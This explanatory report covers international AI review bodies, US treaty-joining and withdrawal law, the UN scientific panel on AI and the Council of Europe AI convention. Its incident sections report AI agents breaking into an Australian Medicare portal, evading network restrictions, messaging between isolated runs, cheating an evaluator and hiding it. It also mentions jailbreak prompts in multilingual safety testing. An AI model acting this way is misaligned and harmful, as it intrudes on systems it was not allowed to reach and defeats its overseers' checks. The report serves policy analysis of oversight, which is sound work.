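# The United States and international tribunals and review bodies for frontier AI

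## What such bodies do, and how the United States joins or leaves them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the systems built on them. Companies in the United States develop most of these models and control most of the computing power behind them, but the models affect every country. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, made a case for international bodies. They argued that a dangerous capability developed in one country can do harm in another, so a state that regulates AI at home may still fail to manage the risk to its own people.

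No international tribunal for frontier AI exists. A tribunal decides disputes or alleged breaches by applying law, and its rulings bind those under its jurisdiction. A review body has less power. It examines systems, companies or states and reports what it finds. The international bodies that review AI today, including a scientific panel at the United Nations, are new and weak. A proposal for a more ambitious frontier AI institution has been under consideration since September 2026, but the United States has refused it.

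### Four functions

Scientific assessment is the mildest thing an international body can do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gathers published research and reports what scientists know and how sure they are. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals for AI bodies, quotes the panel's motto, "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Such assessment is meant to help governments agree by giving them the same facts. Critics cited in the review doubt that the model would work for AI, because climate scientists have rich data, while researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need.

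Some bodies go further and set standards for how companies and governments should act, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. Technical standards bodies have begun to do the same for AI, though Ho and colleagues found in 2023 that this work came with little help with implementation, oversight or certification.

An inspectorate is a review body with a right of access to sites, records or equipment. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Inspectors check whether states or companies are meeting a standard they have accepted or a commitment they have made, so inspection makes little sense until one exists.

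Tribunals adjudicate. The International Court of Justice in The Hague, for example, decides legal disputes between states, but only if those states have consented. Some states consent in advance to future cases, which gives the court what lawyers call compulsory jurisdiction.

People who design AI institutions have written far more about assessment, standards and monitoring than about courts. Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international AI bodies, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and *International AI Institutions* sorts the proposals into seven models. Neither list includes a court, and the closest items are monitoring compliance and enforcing standards.

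### The Medicare portal, June 2026

An incident in Australia shows how the functions differ. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in some reports), an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. This one was assigned to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models.

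Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare server to run commands submitted through a public page that required no account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and left a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

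If an international body had existed, an investigator with no right of entry could have asked OpenAI for the agent's logs, interviewed staff, compared their account with the server records in Canberra and published the findings. How complete the report was would have depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

An inspectorate would not have had to rely on that cooperation. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Inspectors with access to the same records could have found it too, or at least established when the company knew. But Australia had not yet made the reporting of AI-related security incidents mandatory, so inspectors would have had no deadline against which to measure the company. They would also have struggled to repeat the search. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian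 inquiry* reports that OpenAI put the cost of having its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents at more than US$500,000 a day. To do this independently, an inspectorate would need more computing power than any existing AI review body is known to have.

A tribunal could have ruled on whether anyone broke the law and ordered a remedy, but only if a rule was in force and the tribunal had jurisdiction over the respondent. OpenAI is not a state, so it could not appear before the International Court of Justice. Australia would have had to sue the United States, presumably for failing to prevent harm by a company on its territory, and the United States would have had to consent to the case. The founders of a tribunal for frontier AI could let claimants sue companies directly, but enforcing the rulings in a company's home state would still require that state's cooperation.

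Instead, the response was slow and handled nationally. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach and four weeks after its own staff had documented it. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 in the morning. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message the following afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it publicly a few days later while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He told reporters there that Australia had conveyed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

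A taskforce and a forensic investigation followed, and on 6 October a parliamentary committee held a hearing in Sydney. Altman declined to appear. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, came instead and opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but now thought it better to notify early with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. That admission is the best argument for inspection from the hearing, because investigators and tribunals can act on an incident only if they learn of it.

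### How the United States joins

Any body with more power than the Sydney committee would need the consent of the country where the developers are. US law offers several ways to give that consent. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, sorts binding agreements by who has to approve them.

A treaty in the American sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The president must then ratify it. Until then, the United States is at most a signatory, meaning that it has signed the treaty but is not yet bound by its main obligations. A state that has ratified or acceded to a treaty is a party once the treaty is in force.

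The Senate can also attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them. A reservation excludes or limits some of the obligations in the text, an understanding records how the United States interprets a provision, and a declaration states the Senate's position on a related matter. The Senate used this power as early as 1795, when it approved the Jay Treaty with Britain on the condition that an article letting Britain restrict American trade in the West Indies be suspended. Britain ratified without objecting. Reservations make it easier to find 67 votes, but they weaken the commitment. For example, a treaty on AI inspections might pass the Senate with a reservation for military systems, which could exclude much of what other states wanted to inspect.

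Most US international agreements never go through this procedure. Mulligan reports that commentators estimate more than 90% are executive agreements, which the president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Some rest on an earlier treaty, and others on an ordinary law passed by both houses of Congress before or after the negotiation, which is how the United States joined the World Trade Organization. The president can also act alone under his own constitutional powers, as in the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War. Agreements the president makes alone are quick to conclude but fragile. Mulligan writes that if Congress opposes such an agreement and the president's constitutional power over the subject is unclear, nobody knows whether the courts would give it effect.

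Lawyers disagree about whether a law passed by both houses can always replace a treaty, and no court has settled the matter. The legal scholar Louis Henkin thought it always could. John Yoo has argued that agreements on arms control, alliances and human rights must go to the Senate as treaties, while agreements on commerce need not. On Yoo's view, the vote needed to join a frontier AI body could depend on the body's task. Setting rules for companies that sell AI services looks like commerce, so simple majorities in both houses might be enough. An inspectorate that counts chips to keep a military balance looks like arms control and would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

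Governments can avoid all of this by making non-binding agreements. Such agreements carry moral and political weight but do not change anyone's legal powers. *International AI Institutions* notes a trend in US policy towards using them instead of treaties.

Joining a treaty does not always change domestic law, because many treaty provisions are "non-self-executing", meaning they have no direct force in American courts. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty is not domestic law unless Congress has passed a statute to implement it or the treaty itself conveys an intention that it should apply directly. Otherwise, existing US law still governs, but the United States remains bound under international law and can breach the treaty if Congress fails to act. Lower courts have suggested that treaty provisions creating crimes always need a statute. If the United States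 accepted a treaty that let foreign inspectors into data centres, Congress would probably have to legislate before a court could penalise a company that refused to admit them.

Only Congress can appropriate funds, so a president can bring the country into an international organization and then be unable to pay its dues. A federal court remarked in 1925 that treaties, though supreme law, "were ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". During the debate over the Jay Treaty, Alexander Hamilton argued that Congress has a duty to pay for what the president and Senate have promised, and James Madison disagreed. The question is still unresolved.

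### How it leaves

Leaving is easier than joining. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. When President Jimmy Carter terminated the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) a divided Supreme Court declined to decide whether he had the power. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the mainstream legal view is that they may do so if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress has limited withdrawal.

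The dispute is now over that proviso. Congress passed a law in 2023 to stop a president from withdrawing from NATO unilaterally. The Justice Department, however, has argued that Congress could not even require a waiting period before withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on observation flights, because the delay interfered with the president's exclusive powers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the scope of the president's power remains contested for treaties with many members. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, has argued that leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did.

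On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump used the power when he directed the government, in a memorandum, to leave 66 organizations, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The memorandum, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from the UN bodies as ceasing to take part or to pay "to the extent permitted by law", which need not end membership. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), justifies the decision on the grounds that many of the bodies promote climate policies, "global governance" and ideological programmes at odds with US sovereignty, and that taxpayers have spent billions on them for little return.

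The list includes bodies that perform three of the four functions. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity do scientific assessment, the International Law Commission drafts and codifies rules of international law, and a third type of body finishes the work of the UN criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. The list does not include the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates. The two assessment panels may be listed because they deal with climate and nature, so their inclusion does not establish that the administration objects to assessment and accepts inspection. The list may grow, because Trump noted in the memorandum that his review was continuing.

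The case for leaving is strongest where a body costs money, criticises the United States and achieves little. Just Security replies that, in the longer run, US absence from the UN climate convention could make the whole regime less effective and other countries less willing to act. A US withdrawal may therefore damage a body beyond the loss of US dues.

The World Health Organization (WHO) was not among the 66, because Trump had ordered that withdrawal a year earlier, on his first day back in office. The US health department, HHS, cites the organization's handling of COVID-19, failure to reform and lack of independence, and says that the United States completed its exit on 22 January 2026. The WHO has not accepted this. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the current year. CIDRAP's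 *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that the United States gave the notice but left about $278 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid, and that the State Department refused to settle the bill. Fortune (2026) reports that Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar, also objects that the country joined through an act of Congress and can leave only through another.

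In May 2026 a committee of WHO member states agreed to suspend the United States' voting rights from May 2027 if its arrears remain unpaid, which is a penalty for members. Gian Luca Burci, formerly the organization's chief lawyer, said in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026) that the WHO considers the United States a member until it pays. Regardless of whether the United States is still legally a member, the WHO suffered a practical loss, cutting its planned budget by 21% and laying off nearly a quarter of its staff.

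### A scale of participation

The WHO case shows that "member" and "non-member" poorly describe how a powerful state deals with an international body. The scale below runs from most support to most resistance. Partial membership includes everything between full membership and staying out altogether, as well as blocking a body from within.

| Position | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Full party | Ratifies, pays, reports and takes part |
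| Party with reservations | Ratifies, but excludes or limits some obligations |
| Signatory | Signs without ratifying |
| Observer or funder | Attends or pays without joining, and has no vote |
| Absent party | Keeps its legal membership but stays away, or withholds money or reports |
| Outsider | Never joins, or leaves, and ignores the body |
| Blocker from within | Uses a member's rights over appointments, budgets or decisions to stop the body from working |
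| Active opponent | Works against the body or those who cooperate with it, for example through sanctions or a rival arrangement |

The table's order follows conduct more than legal status, and a state's own description of its position may not settle where it belongs. The United States joined the WHO in 1948 as a party with a reservation. It now considers itself outside the organization, while the WHO considers it an absent party. It was still a party to the UN climate convention throughout 2025, but it missed key meetings and failed to file a mandatory report on its emissions. Just Security therefore expected formal withdrawal to change little in practice, even though a non-party may attend as an observer. Trump did more than stay out of the global tax deal negotiated at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. He declared that it had no force in the United States and ordered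 an investigation of foreign tax rules that fall disproportionately on American companies. This puts the country near the bottom of the table on tax, although it remains a member of the organization.

US positions also change with presidents. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in Trump's first term, rejoined in 2021 under Joe Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026.

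## The UN scientific panel on AI

US policy on AI at the United Nations has reversed, much as its policy on the Paris Agreement did. In March 2024, under Biden, the United States led a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. More than 120 other countries co-sponsored or backed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In February 2026, under Trump, the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the members of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

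The reversal is somewhat smaller than the votes suggest. The 2024 resolution was not binding and set up no body. It dealt mainly with using AI for sustainable development and with protecting human rights, so a government could support it and still object to a permanent panel. But the panel's founding resolution connects the two by citing the American text in its preamble and repeating the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from that text in the first topic it sets for discussion among governments.

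### A panel without powers

An advisory group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed the panel. UN members accepted the proposal in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and the General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase close to the IPCC's motto. They can also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary and update the Assembly up to twice a year. They work from existing research, and their remit excludes military AI.

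The panel is a review body that does only scientific assessment. The Assembly gave the members no right to enter a data centre or demand records from a company, and they cannot rule on whether anyone has broken the law. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The panel has little money of its own. The Assembly told Guterres to support it from existing resources and invited states, companies and foundations to donate, provided that the gifts are made public.

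The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote as well, seven months into Trump's second term. The administration was willing to stand alone. At the same meeting, the United States was the only country to vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The absence of a vote does not prove that the United States approved of the resolution, but it weakens the later American complaint about the panel's mandate, because the Assembly fixed that mandate in August 2025.

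The UN then held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. Guterres recommended 40 of them to the Assembly, 21 men and 19 women from all five UN regions. Under the resolution, he had to look for expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The resolution also barred UN employees, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and required every candidate to disclose conflicts of interest.

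The panel members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### The vote of February 2026

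The Assembly could have appointed the panel's 40 members without a vote, but the American representative asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, the Associated Press reported. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, argued that the panel went well beyond what the UN was authorised and competent to do, and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She said the administration was concerned about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

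A panel barred from prescribing policy cannot dictate anything, which is the obvious reply to the objection about mandate. The United States has a better argument than the one Lovelace made. The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, and the panel's reports feed into it. In 2027 the chairs of the second Dialogue are due to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". A government that opposes global rules might reasonably resist at the first step, when it only has to cast a vote. But the later steps would need agreement from governments, and the United States could refuse then too.

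The UN published its selection criteria and the dates of the call for applications, and named the agencies that reviewed them. The resolution did not require Guterres to explain why he preferred his 40 candidates to the other 2,560 or so, which an unsuccessful applicant or a sceptical government might well want to know. Ukraine objected to one person, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI regulation, and abstained on the whole list. The American complaint therefore has some substance, but it is a reason to publish more about the selection and only a weak reason to have no panel.

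The fear of authoritarian influence is harder to assess. Two of the 40 members are Chinese: Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Since no nationality can have more than two seats, China and Russia together can hold at most four. Serving in a "personal capacity" may mean less for a scientist whose government can punish dissent. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said that the members required broad scientific consensus before they included a finding. Under such a rule, four determined members might keep a finding out of a report, but they would struggle to get one included.

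In late 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for informal talks on military uses of AI, a subject outside the scientific panel's mandate. The United Nations record of the meeting lists the five opponents as the United States, Israel, Burundi, Russia and North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime". This suggests that the US objection to UN involvement in AI extends beyond the panel's membership, and that choosing 40 different members would not have won US support.

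Two Americans are on the list even though their government voted against the panel. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota works on data mining and high-performance computing. Martha Palmer, a linguist retired from the University of Colorado, has studied how computers can capture the meaning of words. The vote did not remove them because they were never government delegates, and for the same reason they cannot commit the United States to anything. Both come from universities, not from the companies that build frontier AI.

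### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

The UN launched the Global Dialogue in New York in September 2025 and set its first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year to hear the panel's report and discuss subjects including safety, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries. The two chairs then write a summary, but the Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement powers.

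Five months earlier, in the February debate, the US representative had described the Dialogue and the panel as an overreach, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. A hostile government can do little damage to a meeting that takes no decisions, but the other participants have little control over the main subject of discussion. The panel's preliminary report, sent to all UN members on 1 July, put the US share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%.

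The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* reports that the panel also warned of an "evidence dilemma": by the time governments have evidence, it may be too late for the decisions that matter most. The panel added that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. It also said that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

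The speed of AI progress is another problem for a panel that reports once a year. The panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, or roughly two to three times between annual reports. To keep up, the panel also issues thematic briefs, and it published the first in September.

### The brief on loss of human control

The subject was an incident at two American companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and data. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

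The panel released its brief on 21 September, as heads of government gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. According to Bengio, researchers had expected people to lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was capable enough to act on that goal, and worked in surroundings that did not stop it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

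The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. On this reading, better containment of the agents would solve much of the problem. The panel was more worried that current training methods may lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. In that case, better containment may fail, because a capable enough agent could understand it and plan around it.

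The panel concluded from this that stopping the agents in July gives no assurance that people can control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, estimate how likely one is, or make recommendations, though it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage comparable risks. The panel made some stronger claims in its press release. It wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a broad conclusion to draw from a case that may partly be one of poor security. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Such language gives some support to the American suspicion that assessment will turn into governance.

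The brief relied almost entirely on other people's investigations. The panel's summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR (an American non-profit that tests AI systems), and wider research. METR's investigation was the only one in which outsiders examined OpenAI's records, and OpenAI set the terms. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company let three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, into its offices for a few days and limited their review to the week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

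The panel described events that lasted about two months. For its account of most of that period, it presumably relied on OpenAI's own 38-page technical report, which covers the whole period but in less depth than METR covered its one week. METR's 91-page report also has a known weakness. The researchers used AI models to help analyse the agents' records, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed those models.

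American companies sometimes choose to share more. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR now argues that outside experts investigating serious incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The UN panel has no right to do either. When Guterres welcomed the brief, he could only encourage experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, as the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported.

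OpenAI admitted the central facts, so they are not in dispute. But the panel could not have discovered the incident, and it had no independent way to check whether OpenAI had left anything out. These limits partly explain why its case for more information sharing is persuasive. The panel noted that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

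### Russia adopts the cause

In November 2026 Russia put a draft resolution supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets give 42.

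The 13-point draft affirms a central role for the UN in the global discussion of AI and calls for respect for human rights at every stage of an AI system's use, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes a more pointed text that opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and calls for developing countries to have more access to the technology. The draft does not cover military uses. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

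The United States and the European Union objected to the draft, and the United States was presumably among the 57 countries that voted against it. European governments had voted for the panel's members in February, so the votes against the draft more likely reflect distrust of its sponsor and of a text aimed at Western companies than opposition to the panel itself. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions. Brazil and India voted in favour along with China, so support for the draft went well beyond Russia's usual allies.

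This is the best evidence so far for the American argument about authoritarian influence, but it concerns the politics around the panel. Russia wants to be seen as the panel's defender against the West. The vote does not let Russia or any other government change what the 40 scientists write.

### The climate panel and the question of authority

The IPCC's experience gives some idea of how a US withdrawal affects an assessment body. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 organizations, including the IPCC, but the United States had already been withdrawing from it in practice for about a year. American officials did not attend the IPCC's plenary meeting in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Around the same time, NASA ended a contract for staff who supported the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions.

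American authorship of IPCC reports has probably suffered least. Governments and accredited observer organizations nominate IPCC authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. In 2025 American universities and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, formed an alliance to nominate Americans without going through the federal government. These scientists can still write for the IPCC, but they lose federal support, and scientists employed by the government will find it harder to take part.

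The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States has historically been one of its largest donors. By leaving, the United States therefore incurs no legal debt like the one now in dispute at the WHO, but other governments have to replace its contributions or the panel has to do less.

By leaving the IPCC, the United States most notably gives up its chance to dispute sentences in the summaries for policymakers. Government delegates go through each summary line by line and must agree on the wording by consensus. Without the United States, the remaining governments may find agreement easier. But part of the IPCC's authority comes from governments, including reluctant ones, having accepted the wording, and an administration that took no part can disown it more easily.

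The AI panel never had that source of authority. The UN does not review or approve its findings, and no government can delay or soften them. The strongest answer to the American worry about authoritarian regimes is that China and Russia have less formal control over this panel's text than over the IPCC's. US opposition also hurts the AI panel less than the IPCC, because the panel has no US approval to lose. The drawback is that no government has committed to accepting any of its findings.

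Defenders of the panel can point to its work as evidence that it can keep its authority without US government support. Within eight months of its appointment, it had published a preliminary report and a critical brief about one of the most powerful American AI companies, and the US vote had not prevented either. With or without Washington's endorsement, an independent account of the Hugging Face incident is useful to a government such as Australia's, which is deciding what AI companies should have to report. The support of 117 countries, including most US allies, suggests that there is demand for such accounts.

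The reply is that authority takes more than being read, and that the people who most need to act on the panel's findings are in the United States. If current training methods give agents goals of their own, the companies that use those methods will have to change them, or a government with power over those companies will have to force the change. No government or company is known to have changed a rule or a training method because of the brief. About ten weeks is too short a time to expect such a change, so whether the brief will lead to one is still an open question.

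US support would help somewhat with the panel's shortage of evidence, because a friendly administration could share its own test results and press companies to cooperate. But after the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained that he could not be sure it was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. If members of Congress cannot get this information, a US vote for the panel's members would not be enough to get it for the panel. A US law requiring disclosure would help the panel more than that vote.

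On present evidence, the panel can inform other governments without American support, but it cannot make American developers disclose more to it or change what they do. Its funding is another weakness, because it relies on donations and whatever the UN can spare. If Western governments lose interest, the remaining donors may be the ones whose influence Lovelace warned about. The resolution's requirement to publish contributions would at least reveal who is funding the panel.

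The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel, and on what terms, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The United States will have one vote out of 193 and no veto.

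## AI arrangements the United States helped to create

The United States voted against the UN panel's members, but it helped create three other international arrangements for AI. A human rights treaty and a network of government testing institutes date from the last months of Biden's presidency. The Trump administration launched the third, a statement of shared policy, in June 2026. Only the treaty could bind the United States, and the country would have to ratify it first.

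### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. All 46 members helped draft it. So did the United States, an observer at the Council, and more distant countries such as Japan, Australia and Peru, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States signed that day, alongside the EU, the United Kingdom, Israel and six smaller European countries, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*.

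Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks those companies create.

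The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that Norway and the EU chose direct application, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the convention through its AI Act, which covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based. The United States has made no declaration, but American developers that sell in the EU will still face the EU's version of these obligations.

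The choice the treaty gives states over how to treat companies was largely an American demand. The news site Euractiv reported during the negotiations that the United States led a group of non-EU countries that wanted companies left out unless a state opted to include them, while the European Commission wanted them covered from the start. The final text is a compromise, because a party may not ignore companies. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law who took part in the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that the obligations had so many caveats that they might be hard to enforce. She also called the lighter scrutiny of companies a double standard.

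The compromise can be defended because a treaty without the country where most frontier developers are based would have achieved little, and the Biden administration could hardly have promised to regulate every American company without new laws from Congress. But the Europeans made the concession and the United States has still only signed the treaty, not ratified it, while every state that does ratify can now choose the weaker option.

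Fanucci also criticised the exemption for national security. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. National defence is entirely outside the convention. The United States shares responsibility for these limits with European governments, which also guard their control over security, and the EU excluded military and national security uses from its own AI Act. The exemption could be very wide for frontier AI, because a government that regards its most capable models as strategic assets could argue that much of the work in its laboratories concerns national security.

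Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption might have mattered in the Medicare case, because OpenAI was running the agent internally when it broke into the Australian portal. A test in which an agent can reach a health insurer's server probably carries a risk of such interference, so the convention would have applied if both countries had been parties. Australia helped to draft the convention but has not signed it.

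Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each government must report to the Conference on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The Conference can discuss these reports, make recommendations and help parties to settle disputes amicably. It will have no inspectors, so it will depend on what governments choose to tell it. Each party must also set up or designate oversight bodies at home. These may matter more in practice, because a national regulator, unlike the Conference, can demand documents from a company.

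The Conference does not exist yet. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026, it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so at a meeting in Moldova in May (Council of Europe, 2026). Since the EU is not a member of the Council, the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three from members.

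The United States has taken no recorded step on the treaty since signing it, but has not withdrawn its signature. Ratifying would probably require little of it. It could declare that existing laws and companies' voluntary promises were its "appropriate measures", exclude anything related to national security, and write an occasional report. The other parties could object to such a minimal reading but could not overrule it. The Trump administration has not pursued ratification even on these terms, which suggests that it objects to the principle of international review, or simply that nobody in Washington has a reason to spend time on the treaty.

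### The network of testing institutes

Two months after the ceremony in Vilnius, the Biden administration hosted the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members are government bodies that test AI models or study how to test them. The British government's AI Security Institute lists ten members (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute was the network's first chair.

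For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. In this pilot for larger exercises, they measured the model's academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made up facts when asked about a text it was given.

Singapore's institute led the next test, on whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some prompts asked for help with violent or non-violent crime, some tried to extract private information or get the model to infringe intellectual property, and others were jailbreaks, written to get around a model's safeguards. People and an AI model both graded the answers. The safeguards and the AI grader were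 both more reliable in some languages than in others. A government that relies on English-language tests, or on an AI grader that nobody has checked in its own language, could therefore think a model is safer than it is.

A third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Its participants said they were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored, because methods for testing agents were still immature. The reports on the second and third exercises name participants from all ten members except the United States.

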